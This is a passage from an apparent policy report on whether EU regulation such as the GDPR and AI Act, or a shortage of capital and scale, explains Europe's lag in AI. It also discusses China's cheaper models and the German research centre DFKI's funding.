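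This method relies on the assumption that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the law. If a US tax cut made American deals grow faster, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to the European law. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the law. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but not proven.

The comparison group can also react to the law. If an investor moves one deal from Berlin to Boston, Europe loses one deal and the United States gains one. The gap between them grows by two, so the estimate exaggerates Europe's loss.

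### Venture capital

Jia, Jin and Wagman used this method on technology start-ups that raised money between 2014 and 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. A comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result, so a boom confined to the United States is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

The losses were largest where the fixed-cost theory would predict. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports a fall of about 31% for start-ups that relied more on data, and of 30.3% relative to the United States for those up to three years old. Companies that sold to consumers lost more than those that sold to businesses. First funding rounds fell by 17.8%.

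Jia and colleagues also separated investors by location. All figures are changes for EU start-ups relative to American ones:

| Where the investor was based | Number of deals | Amount per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | −22.2% | −41.9% |
| Another EU country | −15.8% | −35.8% |
| The start-up's own country | −12.1% | −28.1% |

Foreign investors may have found it harder to judge how a national regulator would enforce the law. Their departure matters for sovereign capacity because European start-ups lost money and contacts that local investors did not fully replace. The start-ups that did raise money depended somewhat less on foreign investors, but it would be odd to count this as a success, because it came from foreigners leaving rather than Europeans investing more.

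A later study makes it harder to blame a general European problem. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compared industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use less, on both sides of the Atlantic. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups equally. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones still fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy European industries. But this is a small part of the market, since rounds with only foreign investors made up about 1.3% of the sample in the earlier data.

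The main weakness is the short period the data cover. According to INFORMS, they end in April 2019, less than a year after the law took effect, and the fall was larger in the first six months than afterwards. Investors may have waited until they understood the new rules. Jia and colleagues reply that a short disruption can have lasting effects, since a start-up that misses its first foreign investor also misses that investor's advice and customers. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

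There is good evidence that the GDPR reduced venture investment in its first year, but that evidence does not support the claim that Europe still has a quarter fewer deals because of the law.

### Apps

The most dramatic numbers come from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

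Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss probably didn't matter much. The apps that developers never launched are a bigger concern. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that the law stopped good apps as well as bad ones. Janßen and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps, but this estimate leaves out privacy benefits that users don't notice.

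Their study has no proper comparison group. The GDPR covers every app with users in the EU, wherever its developer is based, so they could not find a large set of apps unaffected by the law.

In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns offered another explanation for the disappearances. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in its store's ten years. More than a month before the GDPR took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared in a single day. Apple, whose developers faced the same law, had always removed old apps, and the total in its store stayed constant between the first and second quarters of 2018.

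This objection is convincing for the apps that disappeared. Attributing the loss of a third of all apps to the GDPR without mentioning Google's purge would be misleading.

Google's purge is a less convincing explanation for the fall in new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that both Google's and Apple's stores gained around 200,000 apps a quarter until mid-2017 and about half as many by late 2018, and the purge can't explain the fall in Apple's store. The app market may have been maturing everywhere, though, and without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how much of the fall that explains.

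They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey relied on developers' own explanations and missed anyone who had left the business. Still, it is direct evidence that the law stopped some products, though on a smaller scale than the headline figures suggest.

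### Data, costs and profits

Apps and start-ups are a small part of the economy. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) covers ordinary companies in software, services and manufacturing. It uses monthly records from a large cloud provider for 2015 to 2021 to compare companies that operated only in the EU with similar ones that operated only in the United States.

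Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 25.7% less data than the American ones and used 15.4% less computing. That was partly the aim of the law, which bars companies from keeping personal data they don't need. Storing less data could still hurt a company that later wants to train an AI model on its records.

Demirer and colleagues estimate from these changes that the GDPR made data 22.4% more expensive to use, with smaller increases for larger companies. The effect on total costs was much smaller, because companies spend far more on computing, staff and equipment than on storing data. Variable production costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. This adds up to €18.1 billion a year across the EU industries they studied.

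These figures exclude multinationals, any effect on innovation, and the value of better privacy. One of the four researchers works for Microsoft, which sells cloud services, but the small effect on total costs does not obviously help the industry's case.

In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) compared the profits and sales of companies around the world with different levels of exposure to European markets, before and after 2018. Profits at technology companies fell by 2.1%, but their sales did not fall. Frey and Presidente's earlier summary of the research, *The GDPR effect*, reported much larger losses of 8% of profits and 2% of sales for companies that sold to the EU. The two sets of figures cover different groups of companies, but the published article is the safer source.

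A fall in profits of about 2% is consistent with the small rise in costs. For example, a software company with sales of €100 million and costs of €80 million makes a profit of €20 million. If its costs rise by 0.62%, it spends about €0.5 million more and its profit falls by 2.5%. A profitable company can absorb that, but a start-up with no profits yet must raise the extra money from investors.

### The French threshold

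The GDPR studies examine a law that covers companies of every size. France provides evidence on the effects of rules that start at a particular size, because companies there face additional labour regulations once they have 50 employees.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied how French labour rules that begin at 50 employees affect patents. Their sample contained 182,347 firms, according to IDP's *Regulation and Innovation*. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. A company with 48 employees that invents something useful will probably need to hire people, which would bring it under the additional rules, so the threshold works like a tax on successful inventions.

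They estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. The effect is limited to small improvements, because a company with a breakthrough expects to grow far beyond 50 employees and has little reason to hold back at the threshold. The GDPR may work differently. Meyers and de Streel cite research in which it appeared to discourage radical innovation and shift effort towards small improvements.

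The French rules concern labour, so the 5.4% can't be applied to the AI Act. But the mechanism is relevant, because a company loses access to the AI Act's simplified quality management system when it reaches 250 employees and stops counting as medium-sized under EU law. This gives small companies a reason to stay small, even though Europe says it wants large AI companies. The effect is probably modest, because it affects only providers of high-risk systems and slightly larger companies also get some relief.

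Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen also warn that their results do not mean the regulations are all bad, because a society that values job security highly may still gain from them. Similarly, a society that values privacy highly may still gain from privacy rules.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, while keeping it available in neighbouring countries. It restored access on 28 April, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

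The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered more than 8,000 users. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around it.

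Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and found different effects. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first result is therefore not proof that the ban halved productivity.

The ban is a poor guide to the effects of regulation. It was short and easy to evade, and the chatbot of early 2023 was far weaker than the AI agents that programmers use now. A four-week ban today would probably do much more damage. But the episode shows how quickly a company can change its product to satisfy a regulator when it wants to keep a market.

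### Products that arrived late

Large American companies have repeatedly released AI products in Europe later than elsewhere. Some of the best-known cases are:

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Delay | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard, now Gemini | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | GDPR: Ireland's regulator wanted more information |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | GDPR: Meta and the Irish regulator disagreed about training data |
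| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act |

The Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors. Apple argued that this would endanger its users' privacy and security.

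Meta went further in September 2024, when it released image-processing Llama models under a licence that excluded developers based in the EU. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable, and its main concern was whether the GDPR allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. Tomić and Dragičević (2026) write in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* that Elon Musk has also named the GDPR as the reason his social network X restricts the use of European data for AI training.

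The companies have an interest in blaming laws they want to change, and a delay puts pressure on regulators. Apple's account has some support, however. Apple Intelligence was available on Macs in the EU in October 2024, and the Digital Markets Act's rules for operating systems covered iPhones and iPads but not Macs. If the GDPR or the AI Act had been the obstacle, Apple would have had to hold back the Mac version too. Apple may still have been able to comply with the Digital Markets Act sooner.

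None of these delays came from the AI Act's high-risk rules. The delays also have a mixed effect on Europe's two aims. When an AI assistant launches late in Europe, users there lose some productivity, but European competitors have more time to win customers. Withholding an open-weight model does more harm to sovereign capacity, because European start-ups could have built their own products on it.

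### Bradford's "false choice"

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told an international AI summit in early 2025 that the EU was "late to the race" because of its regulations, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, had already rejected the view that stricter digital rules inevitably reduce innovation. She attributes the American lead to other advantages, including a single large market, deep capital markets, forgiving bankruptcy laws and an ability to attract talented immigrants.

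The timing supports her argument, because Google, Amazon and Facebook were all dominant years before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Europe had a privacy directive from 1995, but countries applied it differently and its penalties were weaker. If strict digital laws were the main reason for Europe's weakness, Europe should have done much better before 2018 than it did.

Tomić and Dragičević tried to test the argument by examining patent applications around the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. They found no case in which European patenting fell in absolute terms. In privacy technology, EU applications grew by 22.6% after the GDPR and American ones by 47.4%. When they counted only patents with applicants or inventors from more than one country, which they treated as a sign of quality, the EU was ahead, with 70.9% against 44.2%.

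They also examined why the EU spends a smaller share of its economy on research and development than the United States. By their estimate, regulation explained about 2% of the gap, which was not statistically different from zero. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research spending explained far more.

These results are weaker than they look:

- Growth in absolute terms doesn't rule out harm. In the example of the 110 deals, Europe grew and still lost 20 deals.
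- Privacy technology is the field most likely to gain from a privacy law, since companies need it to comply. The losses should appear in advertising, apps and other businesses that use personal data.
- The 2% comes from an index of general product market regulation, such as barriers to starting a business. It doesn't measure the burden of the GDPR or the AI Act.
- A separate test, which compared the EU with a weighted mix of other countries, suggested that the GDPR reduced the share of privacy patents by 4.6 percentage points, though this could easily be chance.

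The patent study does make it hard to believe that European innovation collapsed under regulation. It can't show that the rules were harmless.

Bradford's argument is compatible with the GDPR studies. She explains why the United States was ahead to begin with, while the studies estimate how much one law added to Europe's difficulties. The GDPR could have done damage without being the main cause of the gap.

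The two causes may also make each other worse. Jia and colleagues point out that a country which relies on foreign investment has more to lose from strict data rules, because foreign investors pull back most. If Europe had more capital of its own, the same privacy law would probably have hurt its start-ups less.

### What this means for the AI Act

The GDPR's effects are an imperfect guide to those of the AI Act. The GDPR applies to nearly every company that holds personal data, while the AI Act's heaviest duties apply to a limited set of uses. A European company that makes software for inspecting machine parts may have few duties under either law. Evidence on the GDPR is more relevant to a start-up that sells hiring or credit-scoring software, which handles personal data and will have to follow both laws.

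Demirer and colleagues note that the GDPR tells companies to take "appropriate" measures without saying exactly what these are. The AI Act has the same weakness while its technical standards remain unfinished. If uncertainty caused much of the early fall in investment after the GDPR, clear standards could limit a similar fall under the AI Act.

Companies and investors can react before a law applies. In an early survey of 15 venture capital firms, nine said they would focus on low-risk AI systems and two on high-risk ones, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In a February 2026 survey, 58% of developers in the EU and Britain said regulation had delayed a launch, according to TechRound's *Experts Comment*. But Britain is outside the AI Act, and the Act's high-risk duties did not apply anywhere at the time, so some of the delays must have come from other laws or from preparing for those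 duties.

Attempts to detect such a reaction in market data have been inconclusive. After the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the number of new AI start-ups fell in the EU relative to the United States. In medical AI, however, there was no clear lasting change in product approvals or patents. The start-up figures run to 2023, so an American boom after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would produce the same gap even if the proposal had no effect.

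The AI patent data in Tomić and Dragičević have a similar problem because the period after the proposal is a single year, 2021, when the Act was still a draft. EU applications grew by 97.9%, compared with 78.6% for American applications and 102.3% for those in the rest of the world.

Experience with the GDPR suggests that much of the reaction may still be to come. EU lawmakers adopted it in 2016, but *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* finds that it affected investment considerably less before it applied in 2018 than afterwards. Deals for consumer-facing start-ups, however, had already fallen before 2018.

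Better research will be possible once the high-risk rules apply. Hiring software will have to meet them, while similar business software, such as tools for ranking sales leads, generally will not. Economists will then be able to compare makers of the two kinds of software within Europe, where they share the same capital markets, languages and privacy law, instead of comparing Europe with the United States.

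## Is the real obstacle capital and scale?

Many economists and officials think a shortage of capital and a divided market hold European AI back more than digital regulation does. Frontier AI costs billions before it brings in any revenue, and the company with the most customers can usually spend the most on its next model. Europe has plenty of savings, but little of it reaches young technology companies, which also have to expand across 27 national markets.

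Mario Draghi's *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) is the usual starting point, and people on both sides of the argument about regulation can quote it. It estimated that the EU needed to invest an extra €750–800 billion a year across the whole economy. According to Euronews' *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (2026), it presented AI as Europe's last chance to rejoin the international technology race. But it also warned that excessive regulation, unclear enforcement and burdensome compliance drive talent and investment out of the EU, as *Europe's AI Imperative* (Kasneci, Gasser and colleagues, 2025) points out.

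### How frontier AI rewards size

A developer pays once to train a model, however many people use it. The cost of training depends mainly on the amount of computing. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for €2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs €14 million. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much data, needs a hundred times the computing and costs €1.4 billion.

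Besides the final training run, developers pay for experiments, many of which fail, and for running the model once customers use it. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on computing in 2025 and Anthropic about $6.8 billion, according to data in Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Only about half of OpenAI's total went to serving customers.

Fixed costs give a large company an advantage over an equally capable small one. Suppose two companies each spend €1 billion training a model, charge each customer €30 a year and spend €10 a year per customer on computing. With 10 million customers, the smaller company has an average cost of €110 per customer, including training, and loses €800 million in the first year. With 100 million customers, the larger company has an average cost of €20 and makes a profit of €1 billion, enough to train another model. The smaller company could spend less on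 training, but its model would probably be worse.

Training, revenue and data centres then reinforce each other:

1. A strong model attracts paying customers.
2. Their payments, and the prospect of more, persuade investors to provide money.
3. The developer uses the money to rent more computing, and cloud companies build data centres to supply it.
4. With more computing, the developer trains a stronger model and attracts more customers.

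Revenue alone doesn't yet keep this cycle going. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Investors cover such losses because they expect large profits later. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), nearly four times what private investors put into all European AI companies in 2025.

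Newer companies can still challenge an early leader, however. By early 2026, Anthropic had annualised revenue of $19 billion, not far behind OpenAI's $25 billion, even though ChatGPT had become famous first. Models age quickly and many customers can switch, but Anthropic could take advantage of this only because investors gave it enormous sums, including $13 billion in one funding round in September 2025. A European newcomer with an equally good team would need similar amounts.

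### The investment gap

The figures below on investment and new companies come from Stanford HAI. Those on models and compute come from a speech by Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), as reported in *Lagarde* (Stan, 2026). China's share of compute is what remains after subtracting the American and European shares, so it is an upper limit.

| Measure | United States | China | Europe | Is the UK included? |
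|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $20.9 billion | Yes |
| Growth in that investment since 2024 | 160% | 32% | 7% | Yes |
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.2 billion | Yes |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 639 | Yes |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 1 French, 1 British | Yes |
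| Share of world AI compute, 2026 | About 75% | At most 20% | About 5% | Not stated |

The national totals indicate that the European investment figure includes the UK's $5.9 billion. That leaves at most $15 billion for the EU, about one-nineteenth of the American amount.

Europe had a third as many newly funded AI companies as the United States but only 7% as much investment. This suggests that Europeans start plenty of companies, but that those companies run short of capital when they need large sums. The gap is widest in generative AI, the most expensive field, where Europe received 2% of the American amount, compared with about 14% in the rest of AI.

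Data on growth-stage capital, the large late funding rounds that let a proven start-up expand, fit this pattern. *Panel remarks about the European economy* (Lagarde, 2026) cites a 2024 study by the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, which compared growing companies in the EU with those in San Francisco. Both groups raised similar amounts in their first five years, but by the tenth year the EU companies had raised about 50% less. However, most American cities would also do badly against San Francisco.

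Counts of notable models vary by source and date. The Next Web (2026), using Stanford's data, reported 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, compared with Lagarde's 59 and 35. Europe is far behind by either count.

Private investment figures also leave out what large technology companies spend from their own profits. Stanford HAI puts Google's capital spending in 2025 above $150 billion, which is probably too high, since its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in October 2025 to expect $91–93 billion. Even the lower figure is more than four times Europe's private AI investment. Some of this money reaches Europe. In November 2025, Google promised $6.4 billion for cloud infrastructure in Germany from 2026 to 2029. Three days later, it announced $40 billion for data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas through 2027.

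### European savings and American companies

Lagarde said in a speech in Vienna on 14 September 2026 that European savers were financing AI but that most of their money was going to the United States (ECB, *A new age of capital*, 2026). Euro area households held about €440 billion in American technology companies, according to Shao. Lagarde added that Europeans were financing the boom whether or not they took part in it (Ecker, *Lagarde in Wien*, 2026).

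Buying shares on the stock exchange finances a company only indirectly. A Dutch saver who buys Nvidia shares this way pays the previous owner, not Nvidia. Such purchases push up the share price, which helps a company raise money, buy start-ups and reward its staff, but they don't put €440 billion into American data centres. Moving the same savings into the shares of established European companies would do equally little for a start-up.

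Investors also have too few suitable European shares to buy. Analysts quoted in Euronews' *Why is European money financing the American AI boom?* (2026) say Europe has money and promising companies, but too few of those companies become investments open to ordinary savers. Someone who wants to invest €200 a month in AI can easily buy an American technology fund, while most European AI companies are not listed on any stock exchange.

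More than a third of EU savings sit in cash and low-yielding bank deposits, compared with about a tenth in the United States, according to a November 2024 speech published by the ECB. Banks turn those deposits into loans, which suit a bakery buying an oven better than a company training AI models. If a bank lends €10 million to each of ten start-ups at 8% interest, it earns at most €8 million a year, and a single failure can wipe that out. An investor who invests equally in shares of the same ten companies can lose everything on nine of them and still double their money if the tenth grows twentyfold.

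Pension funds and insurers could take such risks with a small part of their money because they invest for decades. But in Germany, France and Italy, contributions from today's workers pay for most of today's pensions, which leaves less money to invest. Insurers must also follow Solvency II, the EU law on their financial safety. Its standard formula generally requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a 49% fall in the value of unlisted shares, compared with 22% for shares that qualify as long-term investments. This makes stakes in start-ups expensive for insurers to hold. Loosening the rule would free some money for technology, but policyholders would bear more of the risk.

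Even so, Cristina Caffarra, who chairs the Eurostack Initiative Foundation, told the conference Shao covered that Europe's institutional investors manage trillions of euros, much of it in traditional assets. If they moved €20 billion a year into AI companies, private AI investment in Europe would roughly double.

American venture capitalists fill part of the gap and, according to the ECB speech, provide most of the technology investment in Europe. This makes it hard to blame a simple shortage of money, because foreign investors could provide more if they saw enough profitable companies. American investors tend to know their home markets best, and may encourage a start-up to move closer to them. About 12% of the EU's scale-ups (start-ups that have begun to grow quickly) have moved abroad, most often to the United States.

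### Twenty-seven national markets

The EU has 450 million consumers, but a start-up can't reach them all under one set of rules. Suppose a Portuguese company sells AI software to accountants. To open an office in Germany, it has to learn German employment and tax law, and it may need to set up a German subsidiary. Its product must also follow German accounting rules. It has to do much of this again in Poland, in another language. An American competitor also faces differences between states, but it can sell one product in one language to a far larger home market before it needs to expand abroad.

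Investors face similar obstacles. Before a French fund buys shares in an Estonian start-up, its lawyers need to know what the fund could recover if the company failed, which depends on Estonian insolvency law. For a small investment, the legal fees may not be worthwhile.

Lagarde argues that these barriers reinforce each other. A divided market reduces the profit from growing in Europe, and divided capital markets make that growth harder to finance. This is a better explanation than a shortage of savings alone because it also explains why money leaves Europe. A pension fund that invests in California rather than Munich may be responding sensibly to higher profits there.

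National borders also seem to slow the use of AI. Lagarde cites research finding that when a company's estimate of the share of its domestic competitors investing in AI rises by one percentage point, its own expected AI investment rate rises by around 0.6 points. This effect largely stops at the border, so an Italian manufacturer may feel little pressure from a better-equipped rival in Austria, even though both are in the single market.

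### Electricity and the grid

In 2025, electricity for energy-intensive industries cost more than twice as much in the EU as in the United States and around 50% more than in China, according to Lagarde's August speech. Data centres use a lot of electricity, but their chips cost much more than their power, so the price gap is a smaller handicap for AI than it seems.

Suppose a data centre runs at a constant 100 megawatts, costs €4 billion to build and equip, and lasts five years. It uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year:

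| Annual cost | Electricity at €50 per megawatt-hour | Electricity at €110 per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Building and chips | €800 million | €800 million |
| Electricity | €44 million | €96 million |
| Total | €844 million | €896 million |

More than doubling the electricity price raises the total cost by only about 6%. That could still decide where a company builds if it can choose freely between Texas and Germany, but it can't explain why Europe has only a fifteenth as much compute as the United States.

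Waiting for a grid connection may do more damage than high electricity prices. In crowded areas such as Dublin and Amsterdam, developers can wait years for enough power. A company that has bought chips can't leave them unused, since newer chips will soon make them less valuable, so it will build where it can get electricity soonest, even at a higher price. American developers also face queues in some areas, so a European country with spare power and quick permits could compete for data centres despite its prices.

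### Few large technology companies

Large technology companies support AI development by using profits from other products to train models, building data centres for others to rent, and giving start-ups large orders. They also buy start-ups or license their technology, which lets investors take their money out and put it into new companies. In July 2025, for example, Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a start-up that made coding software, and hired some of its key staff.

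Few European companies can buy a start-up for billions. Draghi's report found that nobody had built an EU company worth more than €100 billion from scratch in the previous 50 years. Europe has some smaller buyers, and Ecker mentions that the French model developer Mistral now owns Emmi AI, a start-up from Linz, Austria. But a European founder who wants to sell a company for billions usually has to find an American buyer, and the technology then leaves European ownership.

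This shortage is partly a result of the other problems. If more European start-ups had grown large 20 years ago, they could now pay for frontier models and buy younger companies. More venture capital today can help create such companies, but it can't quickly replace two decades of profits from search engines, online shops and cloud services.

### What has changed since Draghi's report

The European Commission has proposed remedies for several of these causes. "EU Inc." is an optional legal form that would let a company incorporate once and operate under a single set of rules across the EU. A separate package of laws would further integrate national capital markets, and EU leaders have asked legislators to agree on it by the end of 2026. The Commission also wants to help finance AI gigafactories (very large data centres for training advanced models) and a public equity fund for growing technology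 companies.

EU Inc. would help most with the legal costs of growing. Lagarde notes that it deals with only one part of the problem. It wouldn't help companies translate their products, connect data centres to the grid or get insurers to buy unlisted shares. Capital market reform could have a larger effect, but Europe has been slow to deliver it. In *Follow the money*, Lagarde (2024) recalled that she had already called in 2023 for a fundamental change of approach.

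Private AI investment in Europe grew by only 7% in 2025, which doesn't yet indicate a recovery. The most important reforms were not in force at the time, so the slow growth isn't evidence that they have failed. But European companies have had to compete without them during the fastest expansion in the industry's history.

### Could regulation be the cause of small scale?

The capital and regulation explanations partly overlap, because differences between national laws are a large part of what divides the European market. But those differences mostly concern company law, insolvency, taxes and finance. Removing them would not require the EU to give up human oversight of hiring software or people's control over their personal data.

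EU-wide digital rules can make the market less divided. Without the AI Act, France and Germany might each write their own law for hiring software, and a start-up would have to follow both. The benefit depends on consistent enforcement, though. Italy acted alone against ChatGPT in 2023, which showed that a shared law can still have different effects in different countries.

The GDPR studies allow a rough estimate of how much of the investment gap privacy law could explain. Suppose the 26% relative fall in venture deals that Jia and colleagues found was permanent and applied to all European AI investment. Without the law, Europe would have received $28 billion in 2025 instead of $21 billion, still a tenth of the American total. Suppose the amount per deal also fell permanently by 42%, the largest decline they found for any group of investors. Investment without the law would then have been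 about $49 billion, or 17% of the American total.

These calculations assume that losses don't grow over time. If the GDPR stopped a few companies in 2018 that would have become giants by now, the damage could be larger. Still, the law would have to be many times more harmful than the studies suggest to explain most of the gap.

Britain offers another rough comparison. The AI Act doesn't apply to products sold only there, though Britain kept most of the GDPR. It also has one national government and a large financial centre. In 2025, private AI investment per person was about $85 in Britain, $64 in France, $47 in Germany and $840 in the United States. Lighter rules may partly explain why Britain did better than France and Germany, but its figure was much closer to theirs than to America's. Britain also gave up easy access to the single market when it left the EU, so its results don't show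 what lighter rules would achieve inside that market.

Both comparisons suggest that weakening the AI Act would not bring European investment close to American levels. The Act's rules could still do harm, since a start-up that struggles to raise money is less able to pay for compliance.

### China's cheaper models

American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, but this did not produce a large lead. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and by March 2026 Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Kasneci and colleagues see an opportunity for Europe, arguing that DeepSeek-V3 proved breakthroughs don't need enormous budgets because it gave impressive results for a fraction of the usual investment.

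The argument is partly right. Better methods can reduce the computing that a given level of performance requires, and a country without the largest budget can stay close to the frontier. But three things make China's effort look cheaper than it was:

- DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, but said this covered only the final run and left out earlier research and experiments.
- Private investment excludes most public money. Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI, and China announced a further $138 billion state fund in March 2025 for AI and other technologies.
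- It also leaves out what Alibaba, Tencent and other large companies spend on their own models.

A follower can also learn from methods that the leader paid to discover, so its costs are a poor guide to what it would cost to be first. A small difference in reliability can decide whether a program finishes a long task or needs help, so a model that leads by 2.7% on a performance score may be more than 2.7% more useful.

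China's record suggests that Europe needs more than additional venture capital. Europe attracted more private AI investment than China in 2025, including twice as much for generative AI, but produced two notable models by Lagarde's count while China produced 35. Large technology companies and state support probably explain much of this difference. Europe's money is also spread across many countries and small companies, and few of these companies can afford to train a model near the frontier. Concentrating more money on a few developers might therefore achieve more than a general increase in funding, but the losses would be larger if officials or investors chose badly.

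### Frontier models or good use of them?

Europe can gain a great deal from AI that others develop. According to GMT8 Press' *Lagarde* (2026), Lagarde said in Washington in February 2026 that applying AI across the economy might bring larger benefits than producing it. She cited a survey in which EU manufacturers were ahead of American ones in using AI, big data and robots. Lane (2026), in *AI and the euro area economy*, makes a similar point by comparing AI to the internet and to electricity, which benefited factories that had not invented the electric motor.

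Historical evidence supports this view. Stanford HAI cites research by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 3% of the benefit from major technologies. Most of the rest goes to the people and businesses that use them. Leading in AI development also doesn't guarantee wide use. The United States ranked 24th in the share of its population using generative AI, at 28.3%, compared with 61% in Singapore.

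Small European companies have their own obstacles to using AI. Kasneci and colleagues list a lack of specialists, high initial costs, scattered tools and too little knowledge of AI rules. A furniture maker with 40 employees would gain little if a European laboratory briefly had the world's best model, and more from an affordable consultant who could connect an existing model to its ordering system.

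In September, Lagarde put more weight on the risk of depending on foreign AI. If hospitals, railways, banks and tax offices all relied on it, a supplier that withdrew access would affect every sector at once, and a trade partner could use that threat in negotiations over tariffs or digital taxes. This doesn't contradict the February speech, but the more successfully Europe adopts foreign AI, the more it has to lose if access ends.

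Europe doesn't need the world's best model to protect itself against such a threat. A foreign open-weight model a year behind the frontier could keep a hospital working, although Europe would still depend on foreign developers for improvements. Being a year behind could be much more dangerous for work such as defending computer networks against attackers with frontier models.

Wider use of AI also requires data centres. Europe already has too little capacity to meet its own demand, and Lagarde expects the shortage to grow more than sixfold within a decade if current trends continue. She estimates that closing it could cost up to €600 billion over ten years. At €60 billion a year, that is about three times all private AI investment in Europe in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports that a group of economists and former officials wants Europe to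 have 15% of world compute by 2030. Investors may find data centres easier to finance than frontier models, because they can rent the same building to a hospital, a car maker or a model developer without having to guess which European laboratory will succeed.

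## What have public research centres such as DFKI delivered?

Public research centres can build AI expertise without first persuading investors. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) has done this since 1988, training many researchers, helping manufacturers use AI and launching more than 100 companies. This work has not given Europe a frontier model. DFKI's leaders argue that Europe should develop a different, more verifiable kind of AI instead of copying the American approach. AI-written mathematical proofs have since undermined one part of that argument and supported another.

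### How DFKI works

DFKI is a non-profit company run jointly by the state, universities and industry. According to DFKI's *Company Profile*, about 960 researchers and administrators and 600 graduate students work on more than 560 projects. They work in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Osnabrück, Oldenburg and Darmstadt, with laboratories in Berlin and Lübeck and a branch office in Trier. In 2019, DFKI had 640 professional staff and 440 graduate students (DFKI, 2020).

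Despite its close ties to government, DFKI receives no permanent base funding. Its researchers must keep winning grants and contracts. The German parliament's lobbying register, in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists the public grants it received in 2025:

| Source | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Federal research ministry | €25.5 million |
| Federal economics ministry | €9.1 million |
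| Other federal ministries | €8.5 million |
| Six German states | €17.8 million |
| European Commission | €8.6 million |
| Other public bodies | €1.5 million |
| Total | €71 million |

The EU provided only about an eighth of these grants, so DFKI is mainly a German institution, whatever its leaders say about Europe.

DFKI's annual accounts, *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, show that total output fell from €96.2 million in 2024 to €93.8 million in 2025. Revenue rose by 36% to €119.6 million, but much of the increase came from completing and billing earlier work. Public grants equalled about three-quarters of total output. That leaves roughly €23 million for industry contracts and everything else, though grants and the work they pay for can fall in different years.

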